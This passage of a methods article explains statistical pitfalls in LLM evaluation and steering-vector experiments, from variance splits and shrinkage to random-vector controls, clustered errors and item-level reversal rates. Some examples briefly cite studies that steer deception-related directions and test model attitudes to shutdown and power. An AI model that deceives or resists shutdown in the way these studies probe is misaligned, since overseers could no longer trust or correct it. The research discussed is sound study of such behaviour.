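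Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* applies this split to comparisons between models. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error due to real differences between questions was typically less than half the standard error due to sampling answers. Variance is the square of standard error, so real differences typically made up less than a fifth of the total variance when each model answered once. The ratio was about one sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on a software engineering benchmark, so real differences contributed only about 3% of the variance. An intervention on a single model may resemble that case, but Wang measured only right-or-wrong scores and did not study steering.

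Wang's results also support Miller's warning about temperature. On a test of reasoning about code, most of the variation in scores came from sampling noise at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total variation hardly changed. Lowering the temperature had converted sampling noise into apparent differences between questions.

Two tasks can have the same average score but differ in how much results vary within and between questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether arguments are valid. The models were fairly consistent on any one word problem, and less so on any one argument, but their results varied more between word problems than between arguments.

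A split-half check tests whether the differences between items replicate.

1. Divide each prompt's answers into two halves, separately for each condition.
2. Calculate every prompt's change in each half.
3. Correlate the two sets of changes across prompts to get *r*.
4. Convert *r* to the reliability of the full data with 2*r*/(1 + *r*).

In the example with a true standard deviation of 1.5, each half has twice the noise variance, so *r* is 2.25/(2.25 + 8) = 0.22. The reliability is 0.36, which equals the true variance divided by the measured variance, 2.25/6.25.

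The two halves need separate baselines. If researchers run the steered model twice and compare both runs with the same unsteered run, the noise in the unsteered run enters both sets of changes. The changes would then correlate at 0.5 even with no real differences between prompts, assuming equal noise in every run.

Researchers can also rerun the reversed prompts in both conditions and count how many reverse again. In the opening example, only 31% would, the same rate as for any other prompt. About half would if the reliability were 0.36, and all would if the measurements had no noise.

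Any reversal rate needs to be compared with the rate expected from chance. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) rescored models on only the benchmark questions that favoured no model family. They then counted how many pairs of models from different families, originally within one percentage point of each other, swapped places. On four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs did, compared with 11% to 25% for random subsets of matching length and composition. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the rate was in the same range at 34%, but random subsets gave 35%.

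### Shrinkage and the share of items that truly gained

A measured change is a poor estimate of an item's true change when the reliability is low. Extreme values are extreme partly by luck, so a better estimate moves each one towards the mean:

shrunken change = mean + reliability × (measured change − mean)

If true changes and noise both follow bell curves, the same information gives the probability that an item's true change is positive. With a mean of 1 and a reliability of 0.36:

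| Measured change | Shrunken change | Chance that the true change is positive |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1.72 | 92% |
| −1 | +0.28 | 59% |
| −3 | −0.44 | 36% |
| −6 | −1.52 | 10% |

An item that fell by 1 unit is more likely to have gained than lost.

The true change is positive for Φ(1/1.5), or 75%, of items. Counting the positive measured changes gives Φ(1/2.5), or 66%, because noise pushes the share towards one half. Counting the positive shrunken changes gives 87%, which is too high because shrunken estimates lie closer together than the true changes do. Researchers can instead calculate the share from the estimated spread of the true changes, or average the probabilities in the last column over all items.

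This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that changes follow a bell curve, which can be badly wrong when they are skewed, as they are for the ten prompts. Shrinkage can also hide severe failures. A measured loss of 40 units would shrink to about 14, although noise with a standard deviation of 2 could plausibly explain only a few units of it. Researchers should rerun such an item instead of shrinking its measured change.

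### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates the average effect, the spread of true effects and the shrunken effect for each item all at once. For a yes/no outcome, it can take this form:

log-odds of the behaviour on prompt *i* = bᵢ + (β + ζᵢ) × T

T is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, bᵢ is the prompt's starting level, β is the average effect, and ζᵢ is the difference between the prompt's effect and that average. In the model, the ζᵢ follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation, τ, is estimated from the data. The estimated share of prompts with a positive effect is Φ(β/τ).

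Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, used this approach to compare two classifiers over many datasets, and showed that analysing the datasets together reduces the error in each estimate. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, applied it to language model evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that Miller's error bars need 20 to 30 results per group, which is more than some expensive agent tests provide. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, closer to the reasoning score because most of the questions were reasoning questions. Their model puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

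Luettgau and colleagues also conclude that two models perform equivalently if the interval for one lies inside the interval for the other. That rule seems too loose, because an estimate from very little data has an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. It is safer to judge equivalence against a smallest effect of interest chosen in advance.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on question-answering and agent benchmarks. On the agent benchmark, a multilevel model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled groups. By contrast, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a toolkit that mostly uses conventional intervals. The toolkit focuses on means because medians hide what happens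 in the tails.

Education researchers have the most experience with effects that vary by item. Their items are test questions answered by many students, only some of whom were assigned to a programme. In *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024) fitted models like the one above to 75 datasets from 48 randomized trials, with 5.8 million answers. Some programmes affected all questions about equally, but others had very uneven effects. One literacy programme helped far more with some vocabulary words than with others, perhaps because its lessons had covered the words it helped with most.

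Uneven effects add uncertainty about questions that were not on the test. If SE is the standard error from a model that assumes the same effect on every item, then with *I* items the standard error becomes

√(SE² + τ²/*I*)

In the most extreme dataset, the standard error more than quadrupled, as if the sample had shrunk to less than a sixteenth of its size. Adding questions would have fixed this, but testing more students would not. Likewise, sampling more answers to the same 50 prompts doesn't show how an intervention affects other prompts.

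Gilbert and colleagues also calculate a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the effect on a new item. Suppose the earlier example, with a mean change of 1 and a true standard deviation of 1.5, came from 400 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is about 0.8 to 1.2, but the prediction interval for a new prompt is roughly −2 to +4. A new prompt could therefore show a decrease even though the average change is clearly positive.

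*Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast in 24 antidepressant trials that rated patients on 17 symptoms. The drugs helped on average, but the standard deviation of the effects across symptoms was nearly as large as the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, the drugs would fail to improve up to about one symptom in six.

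These benefits depend on letting the effects vary. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) simulated experiments in which the effect varied between people but always averaged 2. A hierarchical model that assumed a constant effect gave substantially biased estimates of that average. Reporting the plain mean change beside any model's estimate is sensible because it lets readers see whether the two disagree.

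### Exact scores and reworded prompts

Measuring a logit difference on a fixed prompt involves no sampling, so a second run gives the same number apart from tiny rounding differences. A negative change is therefore a real reversal for that exact wording. Miller recommends using token probabilities instead of sampled answers wherever possible. This doesn't remove the noise if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the final logits then depend on the sampled reasoning.

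An exact result for one wording may still fail to hold for another. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier tests in which paraphrasing a political statement was enough to flip a model's answer. Stable answers are no protection. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models select genes from a table of experimental results, and two similar instructions led to different selections even though each gave very stable results over repeated runs. (One instruction emphasized statistical significance and the other effect size, so the models may partly have been doing what they were told.)

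Suppose steering changes a question's logit difference by +0.6 in its original wording and by +0.2, −0.5 and −0.3 in three paraphrases. Steering appears to work on the original wording, but the average change across all four wordings is zero. Whether to treat this variation as noise depends on the claim. If the claim is about a fixed list of prompts, each change is exact. If it is about how steering affects a question however users phrase it, wording is another source of random variation, and researchers can estimate it with the same variance split, using paraphrases in place of repeated answers. They should not count the paraphrases as independent prompts.

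*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes a related standard that when an experiment changes one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, the effect should exceed that of harmless rewording. A separate check is to vary the text used to build a steering vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built vectors with seven kinds of prompt, and for all seven the effects varied widely across test questions.

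### Explaining why effects differ

Once the differences between items have proved real, researchers usually want to know what predicts them. The baseline score is an obvious candidate, but noise in it creates a false pattern known as regression to the mean. If every prompt's chance of showing the behaviour rises from 40% to 50%, and each prompt is answered once per condition, the prompts that did not show the behaviour at baseline go from 0% to 50% on average, while those that did go from 100% to 50%. The intervention seems to have opposite effects on the two groups, although it raised every prompt's chance by 10 points.

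The pattern arises because an unusually high baseline makes the change look unusually low. If the effect is constant, a line fitted to the changes against the measured baselines has a slope of

−(noise variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

where both variances refer to the baseline scores. The remedy is to sort the prompts by one set of baseline answers and calculate the changes from another. In the example, both groups then gain ten points on average. Logit differences on fixed prompts avoid this trap, but they can still show a real link with the baseline, for instance because very strong steering pushes all prompts towards the same value.

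The choice of scale can create another false pattern, because the same gain in logits can produce different gains in percentage points. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues regard these differences as a statistical artefact, and the log-odds model above does not treat them as real variation.

Even a real link between an effect and the baseline can be misinterpreted. In *Disentangling Person-Dependent and Item-Dependent Causal Effects*, Gilbert, Miratrix and colleagues examined a reading programme whose effect seemed to depend on children's earlier scores but actually depended on how easy each question was. Total scores cannot separate the two explanations, because weaker and stronger students differ in which questions are within their reach. The same ambiguity arises when one intervention is applied to several language models and the weaker models gain more, and resolving it requires the results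 for each question.

Interaction terms test whether a feature of the items, such as the topic or whether the target answer is option A or B, predicts the effect. In a paired design, this amounts to regressing each item's change on the feature. The proportional drop in τ² after adding the feature measures how much of the real variation it explains. If τ² falls from 2.25 to 0.90, the feature explains 60%. In the antidepressant data, separating mood symptoms from physical ones explained about half of the real variation.

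Quantiles of the changes show how much the items vary, but not why. The 5th percentile shows how much the worst-affected items declined, but noise exaggerates it. In the example with a true standard deviation of 1.5, the 5th percentile is −3.1 for the measured changes and −1.5 for the true ones. These quantiles also differ from the change in each quantile of the scores. If two prompts swap scores, the distribution of scores stays the same even though one prompt got worse.

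Testing many subgroups produces false alarms. With ten independent subgroups and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 40%. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The test should also compare the subgroups directly. If the mean change is 0.5 in one subgroup and 0.3 in another, each with a standard error of 0.2, only the first differs significantly from zero, but the difference of 0.2 between them has a standard error of 0.28 and could easily be chance.

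A feature can have a significant corrected p-value without being the cause of a difference. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested seven associations between features of 50 prompts that ask models to grade answers and how well the models agreed. Only strictness about the output format remained significant after the Holm correction (p = 0.0007). Agreement, where 1 is perfect, rose by 0.076 with each step up a four-level strictness scale. With the other features held fixed, the rise shrank to 0.031 and was no longer significant (p = 0.17). In a set of prompts written to vary strictness, it was only 0.005.

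## Baselines, related prompts and tuned settings

A direction share of 80% can be weak evidence for an intervention even if every change is real and counted correctly. A random vector might have produced the same share. The prompts might be variations on a few templates, in which case they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. Or the researchers might have tried many layers and strengths and reported only the best result. Mean changes can be weak evidence for the same reasons.

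### Control directions

The sign test compares the direction share with one half, which is the right benchmark only if an arbitrary intervention of the same size would raise the logit difference on about as many prompts as it lowers it. Interventions that damage the model often don't meet this condition. Suppose the target answer starts with a lower logit than the alternative on 70 of 100 prompts, and a vector unrelated to the behaviour moves every logit difference halfway to zero. The logit difference rises on those 70 prompts, so the direction share is 70% and the sign test gives p = 0.00008. A steering vector that raised the logit difference on 72 prompts would be well above the benchmark of 50 but only two prompts above the unrelated vector.

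As a control, researchers apply a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, at the same layer and strength, and compare the two vectors' results on each prompt. For a direction count, they can run McNemar's test on the prompts where only one vector raised the outcome. For a mean, they subtract the outcome with the random vector from the outcome with the steering vector.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the next event in a story would be social, such as a change in a relationship. They turned the probe into a direction and used OLMo-3.1-32B to write stories under four conditions: no steering, adding the direction, subtracting it, and adding one random vector of the same length. Each condition used 100 matched random seeds at each of six strengths, for a total of 2,400 stories. Another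 model labelled the events without being given the condition. The table gives the difference in the average share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths.

| Comparison | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector vs no steering | −6.6 | −7.8 |
| Direction added vs no steering | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Direction added vs random vector | +23.7 | +33.9 |
| Direction subtracted vs no steering | −24.4 | −32.7 |
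| Direction subtracted vs random vector | −17.8 | −24.9 |

The random vector made the stories significantly less social (p = 0.007 and 0.004), so a significant effect does not on its own show that a vector represents "unsociability". The random vector produced about a quarter of the drop seen when subtracting the real direction. Comparing with no steering therefore overstates the effect of subtracting the direction and understates the effect of adding it. At strength 8, adding the direction has a significant effect compared with the random vector (a gain of 6.7 points, p = 0.006) but not compared with no steering (3.6 points, p = 0.15).

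Steering in the opposite direction is another useful check. In a pilot with a second model, Gemma-4-31B, adding the direction at strength 8 lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9. At strengths 16 and 32, every steered story degenerated into text with no events, which counted as a share of zero. A study that only subtracted the direction would have found the large, significant drop it predicted, because the model had stopped writing stories.

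Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their one random vector is a single draw, and another might have behaved differently. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports the range of scores over six random directions. On prompts where the model could deceive by leaving something out, the model's average deception score was 49.7 without steering. At a strength of −1.5, the six random directions gave scores from 40.2 to 63.8. On prompts about making things up, the unsteered score was 6.2, and a direction derived from instructed deception reduced it to 3.7 at the same strength. That is a 40% drop, but 3.7 is still within the random directions' range of 3.1 to 11.8. At a strength of −1, the same direction reduced the score to 1.3, below the random directions' range of 4.1 to 10.5.

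Even a result outside the range of six random directions is only moderate evidence. If the steering vector were just another random direction, it would have the lowest score of the seven one time in seven. Reducing that chance to one in twenty requires 19 random directions. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to features, which are interpretable components of a model's internal computation. It steers random groups of features, each the same size as the group under study, and uses the results as the null distribution. Yu and colleagues compared their directions with the unaltered model, a random direction and a shuffled-label direction, and required success in all three comparisons.

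### Suppression against amplification

Some experiments compare two interventions with each other but not with the unsteered model. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered features of Llama 3.3 70B whose labels mention deception or roleplay. They mainly tested whether these features affect the model's claims to be conscious. To see whether the features also affect honesty more generally, they applied the same steering to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Average truthfulness was 0.44 when they suppressed the features and 0.20 when they amplified them. Truthfulness was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare.

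Neither score is for the unsteered model, so the gap of 0.24 doesn't show what suppression did. If the unsteered model scores 0.20, suppression made it more truthful and amplification had no effect. If it scores 0.44, suppression had no effect and amplification made it less truthful. If it scores 0.60, both made it less truthful. The count of 28 out of 29 is possible in all three cases. This comparison supports only the claim that the model was more truthful with suppression than with amplification. Berg and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion, that suppression increased factual accuracy.

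The count also covers categories rather than questions, which makes the effect look more consistent than it may be. If each question had one right-or-wrong answer per condition, averages of 0.44 and 0.20 mean that suppression did better on 24% to 44% of questions and worse on up to 20%. (The paper's *t* statistic of 6.76 is too low for 817 such pairs, which would give at least 8.5, so the scoring may have been more complicated.) Averaging over a category hides most of this variation. If suppression did better on 34% of questions, worse on 10% and no differently on the rest, it would have the higher average in about 95% of categories of 22 questions. With larger categories, that figure would be closer to 100% even if the effect on individual questions were the same.

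### Prompts from the same template

Researchers often make prompts from templates, such as the same question asked about different cities. If a vector works on one version of the question, it will probably work on the others too, so the other versions add little evidence. For example, an experiment might have four templates with five prompts each. The vector has the same effect on all five prompts from a template, and the effects for the four templates are +1.0, +0.8, +0.6 and −0.4.

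| Unit of analysis | Rose | Mean change | Sign test p | t-test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 15 of 20 | +0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0007 |
| Template | 3 of 4 | +0.5 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The direction share is 75% and the mean is +0.5 in both rows, but the apparent precision in the first row comes from counting each result five times. Prompts from one template usually resemble each other less than this. If each template has *m* prompts whose changes correlate at ρ, the variance of the mean is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of

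1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so a hundred prompts provide about as much evidence as 27 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors account for this correlation without requiring an estimate of ρ. The usual standard error squares each prompt's deviation from the mean, whereas the clustered version first adds up the deviations within each template and then squares the totals:

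SE = (1/*n*) × √(sum over templates of (total deviation in the template)²)

Deviations with the same sign reinforce each other in the totals, so the standard error grows. In the example, it rises from 0.12 to 0.27. (With so few templates, even that is too low. The standard error of the four template means is 0.31.)

The bootstrap can also handle clusters, and it works for direction shares and medians as well as means. Researchers draw templates instead of single prompts, and include all of a template's prompts each time they draw it.

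*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a study of the software through which AI agents write code, resamples whole code repositories 20,000 times to get 95% intervals, since tasks from one repository have much in common. Its main sign test counts individual tasks, but a second sign test averages the differences within each repository and counts repositories.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows how much the unit of analysis can matter. It compared a fast classifier called Jev with several language models, including Gemini, at grading text against written criteria. In one test, the graders judged 75 turns of dialogue on eight criteria each, for a total of 600 judgments. Gemini alone agreed with the human label on 59 of these, and Jev alone on 37 (p = 0.032). But a grader that misreads one turn can get several criteria wrong at once. When the results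 are counted by turn, Gemini did better on 25, Jev on 17, and they tied on 33 (p = 0.28).

That increase in the p-value is partly because the count by turn also discards the size of each lead, treating a lead of one criterion the same as a lead of five. Resampling turns keeps the sizes and gives Gemini a lead of 3.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +7.8. The evidence is therefore a little weaker than p = 0.032 suggests but stronger than p = 0.28 suggests.

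Accounting for clustering can strengthen a result. On a set of 60 dialogue replies, the judgment-level test of another model, Luna, against Jev gave p = 0.10, but resampling replies gave Luna a lead of 4.0 points with an interval from +0.3 to +7.7. This can happen when the graders' advantages partly cancel out within each reply. However, the 60 replies came from only 12 conversations, and when Rao and Callison-Burch resampled conversations instead, the interval widened to include zero. Across the 12 comparisons in which they could resample shared prompts, questions or conversations, nine intervals widened and four conclusions changed, though one change made a lead of Jev's significant.

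The right unit of analysis is usually the largest group within which items share something that could affect the result, but there may be few such groups. *ValueBlindBench* (2026), which tests language models as judges of investment decisions, resamples five market regimes. Five groups allow only 126 distinct resamples, so the resulting intervals are rough. Even if all five groups show an effect in the same direction, a sign test gives a two-sided p of 0.06.

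### Shared baselines and repeated judges

Items with unrelated prompts can still be related. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested ways to reduce bias in language models that choose the better of two answers, such as asking twice with the answers in swapped order. The original version of the paper tested four methods on five models, and agreement with human choices improved in 18 of the 20 combinations. It reported p < 0.001 on a sign test, but warned that the combinations were not fully independent because they all used the same 400 pairs of answers.

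The 20 combinations also shared only five baseline runs, because all four methods for a model were compared with the same unmodified run. If that run scored two points too low, all four methods would appear two points better than they were.

After reviewers objected, Soumik replaced the sign test with a multilevel model for each judge that included a term for each pair of answers. Five of the 20 combinations had p-values below 0.05. The largest gain was 11.5 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small and not significant. The revised analysis is more useful than the count of 18 out of 20 because it shows which models benefit and by how much.

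Reusing control answers causes the same problem. *mimeo* (2026) tests whether AI agents do better with instructions compiled from experts' public writing. The agent without these instructions answered each task once, and that answer served as the control for four experts. The paper therefore averages the four comparisons for each task, which reduces 32 comparisons to 8 independent units in one experiment and 24 to 6 in another.

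### Choosing settings on the test prompts

A steering experiment involves many choices, including the layer, the strength and the examples used to build the vector. Trying 32 layers at six strengths gives 192 settings. If none has any effect, the direction share over 100 prompts will vary around 50% with a standard error of 5 points. The best of 192 independent results would be about 64% on average, and a sign test on 64 out of 100 gives p = 0.007. In practice, neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the best share would usually be lower than 64%, but it would still overstate the effect.

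Selection also exaggerates real effects, because the best-scoring setting usually scored well partly by chance. In Jung and colleagues' 30-seed pilot, adding the direction at strength 4 significantly increased OLMo's share of social events, by 12.3 points. With 100 seeds, the increase was 5.9 points and no longer significant (p = 0.055).

The standard remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets. Researchers build the vector from the first, choose the layer and strength on the second, and calculate the direction share and mean change only once, on the third, which is the test set. All prompts from one template should go into the same set, or the test set will contain near-copies of prompts that influenced the choice of layer and strength.

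Jung and colleagues chose the layer without looking at steering results. They trained probes on 300 stories and picked the layer whose probe best predicted social events in 100 others. But they chose OLMo over Gemma because steering had worked on it in the pilot. All 30 pilot seeds also reappear among the 100 in the main experiment, so, as they acknowledge, it is not an independent replication. The overlap probably doesn't explain the result. If the pilot seeds gave the same results in both experiments, the other 70 show gains of about 19 points at strength 16 and 24 at strength 32. The choice of model is more of a concern for generalization, since the method worked in only one of the two models they tried.

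Control directions should go through the same selection as the steering vector. If researchers report the best of 32 layers for the steering vector, they should do the same for each random vector. This also applies when a procedure picks a strength for each prompt, as in the shutdown study. With five strengths to choose from, a useless vector would raise the metric on about 97% of prompts at one or more strengths if its five effects were independent. The effects won't be independent, but the share could still be well above one half.

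### Correcting for many tests

When a paper reports many settings instead of only the best, readers need p-values corrected for the number of tests. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev with language models 27 times, so they could expect one or two false positives at the 0.05 cutoff. The Holm correction raises the p-value for Gemini's judgment-level result from 0.032 to 0.63. Of the eight differences that were significant when they resampled whole units, four remained significant after the correction.

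In Soumik's results, the choice of test still matters after correction. Three of the 20 combinations remain significant with the multilevel model, but only two with McNemar's test. The tests disagree on the gain of 7.3 points from asking Claude to reason before choosing, which had an uncorrected p-value of 0.0009 with the multilevel model and 0.004 with McNemar's test.

Papers should also state which tests the correction covers. Jung and colleagues corrected for the two directions within each strength, but not for the six strengths. The results at strengths 16 and 32 would pass either way, because their corrected p-values were below 0.001 and would stay below 0.006 if multiplied by six. A result that only just passed at one strength would fail if the correction also covered all six strengths.

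Holm's method is stricter than necessary when settings give similar results, as neighbouring layers do. A version of the sign-flip test avoids this by flipping the sign of each prompt's changes in all settings together, recording the best result from any setting, and repeating this thousands of times. The best real result must exceed most of these best random results. Because the flips preserve the similarity between settings, 32 nearly identical layers count as little more than one test. With templated prompts, all the prompts from a template should flip together.

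Tests based on resampling can't produce arbitrarily small p-values, which sometimes makes a correction for multiple tests impossible to pass. In a secondary analysis of their probes, Jung and colleagues ran 1,300 tests with 10,000 resamples each. The smallest p-value this could give was about 0.0001, but the Holm correction required one below 0.00004, so no result could have been significant, however large the effect. They noticed this and told readers not to treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect.

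Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data, which limits how much researchers can select settings and analyses based on the results. For a steering study, the plan would fix the layer, strength, prompts, control directions, treatment of ties and main outcome. It can legitimately specify a direction-only test. *Same Model, Different Harness* uses the sign test because its hypothesis, fixed in advance, was about the direction of the effect across tasks. It reports the averages separately to show the size of the effect.

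The registered plan for *mimeo* included a sign test on 224 ratings from two judges. The test was invalid because both judges had rated the same 112 pairs of answers, so the ratings weren't independent. If the judges had agreed on every pair, counting both sets of ratings would have turned 66 wins out of 112 (p = 0.07) into 132 out of 224 (p = 0.009) with no new information. The paper explains this problem and leaves the test out.

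## Steering vectors that move some prompts the wrong way

Early papers on steering mostly reported average effects. In 2024, Tan and colleagues published what they describe as the first analysis of how the effect varies from one question to the next. They found that steering pushed many answers away from the target, and for several behaviours it did so on nearly half of the questions.

### A slope for each question

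Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to things like shutdown and power. Each question offers two answers, one of which matches the behaviour the dataset covers. A question about short-sightedness, for example, might offer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They built a vector for each dataset from 40% of its questions, used another 10% to choose the layer, and tested the vector on the remaining 50%. They did this for Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

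Their measure of "steerability" is the slope of a line fitted to the logit difference at seven steering strengths. If *y*(λ) is the logit difference at strength λ, the slope works out as

slope = [1.5 × (*y*(1.5) − *y*(−1.5)) + (*y*(1) − *y*(−1)) + 0.5 × (*y*(0.5) − *y*(−0.5))] / 7

The slope for a whole dataset is the average of the slopes for its questions, so a minority of steep positive slopes can make it positive even when most are negative. The slope compares steering towards the behaviour with steering away from it and does not use the unsteered score, *y*(0), so it can be positive even if steering towards the behaviour lowers the score. Suppose a question's logit difference falls by 1, 2 and 3 at strengths of −0.5, −1 and −1.5, and by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at the matching positive strengths. The slope is +0.9, so Tan and colleagues would count the question as steerable, but someone who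 compared a strength of 1 with no steering would count it as reversed. Reversal rates from studies that use different definitions are therefore not strictly comparable.

In every dataset, the slopes ranged widely and some were negative. The slopes mostly formed a single cluster in datasets with a high typical slope, such as the questions about whether the model would accept a new and neutral goal. They often formed two clusters in datasets with a low typical slope, such as the questions about short-sightedness, and in some of these datasets one cluster was below zero. A vector with a typical slope near zero can therefore have strong effects in opposite directions on different prompts.

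### Option A or option B

The format of the questions explained part of this. The matching answer was option A on some questions and option B on others, and in many datasets it was "Yes" on some and "No" on others. In many datasets, steering worked much better when the matching answer had a particular letter or word, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these arrangements when they built the vectors, which should have kept a vector from simply pushing the model towards one letter. The favoured letter was B for the questions about accepting a neutral goal and A for one of the sets about self-awareness.

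An invented example shows how this produces reversals. Suppose the slope averages +1.5 when the matching answer is B and −0.5 when it is A, with equal numbers of each. The overall average of +0.5 looks like modest success, but the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on a typical question whose matching answer is A. If the slopes also have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the total variance is 2, and the letter of the matching answer accounts for half of it.

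Tan and colleagues calculated this fraction for each dataset, first for the letter and then for what the choice of "Yes" or "No" added. The two features explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter would not help, because the correction shifts the scores with and without steering equally, so the difference between them stays the same.

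The ranking of the 40 datasets by slope was similar in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The amount of variation within each dataset was less similar between the two models, with a correlation of 0.47. Trying other layers did not fix steering on the worst datasets, since the layer already in use was nearly always the best.

They also tested whether a vector still works after the prompt is changed, for example by adding a system message that tells the model it has the opposite trait. The slopes before and after such changes had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but on average steering worked less well after the change. It also transferred less well when the change made the unsteered model behave differently. This is a problem in practice, because people usually steer a model to make it do something it otherwise wouldn't.

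### A third of prompts reversed

One possible remedy was to build the vectors from better examples. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of building them for 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. One was the standard method. The other six added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, each with and without the answer filled in. They tested every vector on 500 plain questions per behaviour at a strength of 1.

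In Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, all seven steering methods raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly the best. But about a third of the items moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 29% to 43% across methods and from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

If steering moves a third of items the wrong way and leaves none unchanged, the mean change is still positive as long as the average loss is less than twice the average gain. If the changes are normally distributed, a reversal rate of one third implies a standard deviation about 2.3 times the mean, a spread that the mean alone doesn't show. Averaging over the 36 behaviours also hides differences between them. Steering moves nearly all items the same way for some behaviours, but moves about half the wrong way for others.

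Sampling noise does not explain these reversals, although some might change sign if the question were reworded. The overall rate doesn't show which items reversed. The thesis compares the seven vectors for each behaviour item by item. Across behaviours, many correlations between vectors were above 0.8, so a behaviour that was hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. Across individual items, the correlations were much more mixed. Vectors built from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so they tended to move most the items that those vectors moved least. Two vectors can therefore have the same mean and reversal rate but fail on different prompts, so the third of items that reversed under one vector is not a fixed group of prompts that resist steering.

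### Predicting which behaviours will reverse

The thesis also examines why some behaviours are much easier to steer than others. A steering vector is an average of activation differences, and it represents most of them well only if they point in roughly the same direction.

Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A second measure, the discriminability index, is a measure of how well the vector separates the two kinds of activations. After the activations are projected onto the line through the two group averages, the index is the distance between those averages divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. Both measures predicted the slope ranking, the mean change and the reversal rate across the 36 behaviours.

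The share of items that moved the wrong way and the mean size of the change agreed well in this comparison. For the six most steerable behaviours, the mean change was 2.12 to 3.15 logits, depending on how Braun built the vectors, and 9.5% to 22.5% of items moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half of the items moved the wrong way, and the mean change was negative for some of the vectors.

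If the changes follow a bell curve, share and size rank behaviours in the same order only if the spread grows more slowly than the mean. Tan and colleagues found that more steerable datasets also tended to have more variable slopes, though the relationship was loose.

Another reason to trust the share more than the mean when comparing behaviours at a fixed strength is that differences pointing in different directions partly cancel, which shortens the steering vector. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would equal the vector's length divided by theirs, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

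A strength of 1 adds the vector without rescaling it, and the least steerable behaviours usually had shorter vectors, so they received a weaker push. That alone would shrink their mean change. But if the effect on each item is roughly proportional to the vector's length, a shorter vector doesn't turn gains into losses, so it can't explain why the reversal rate rose to one half. The higher reversal rate suggests that the vector pointed in the wrong direction for many items.

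Braun calls these findings correlations, and one result in the thesis is evidence against the simplest causal explanation, that closer agreement between the individual differences makes steering more reliable. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, vectors built from only ten questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from the full data. Yet steering with them was no more reliable, so although agreement predicts which behaviours are easy to steer, raising it with better prompts did not make difficult behaviours easier. Braun's preferred explanation is that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction in the model, so no choice of training prompts can produce a good vector for them.

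The thesis also reports that, for hard-to-steer behaviours, the two kinds of activations overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained classifier found another direction that separated them almost completely. This is weak evidence, because with 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. To show that the behaviour has a direction of its own, the classifier would have to separate activations that were not in its training data.

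### Direction accuracy and effectiveness

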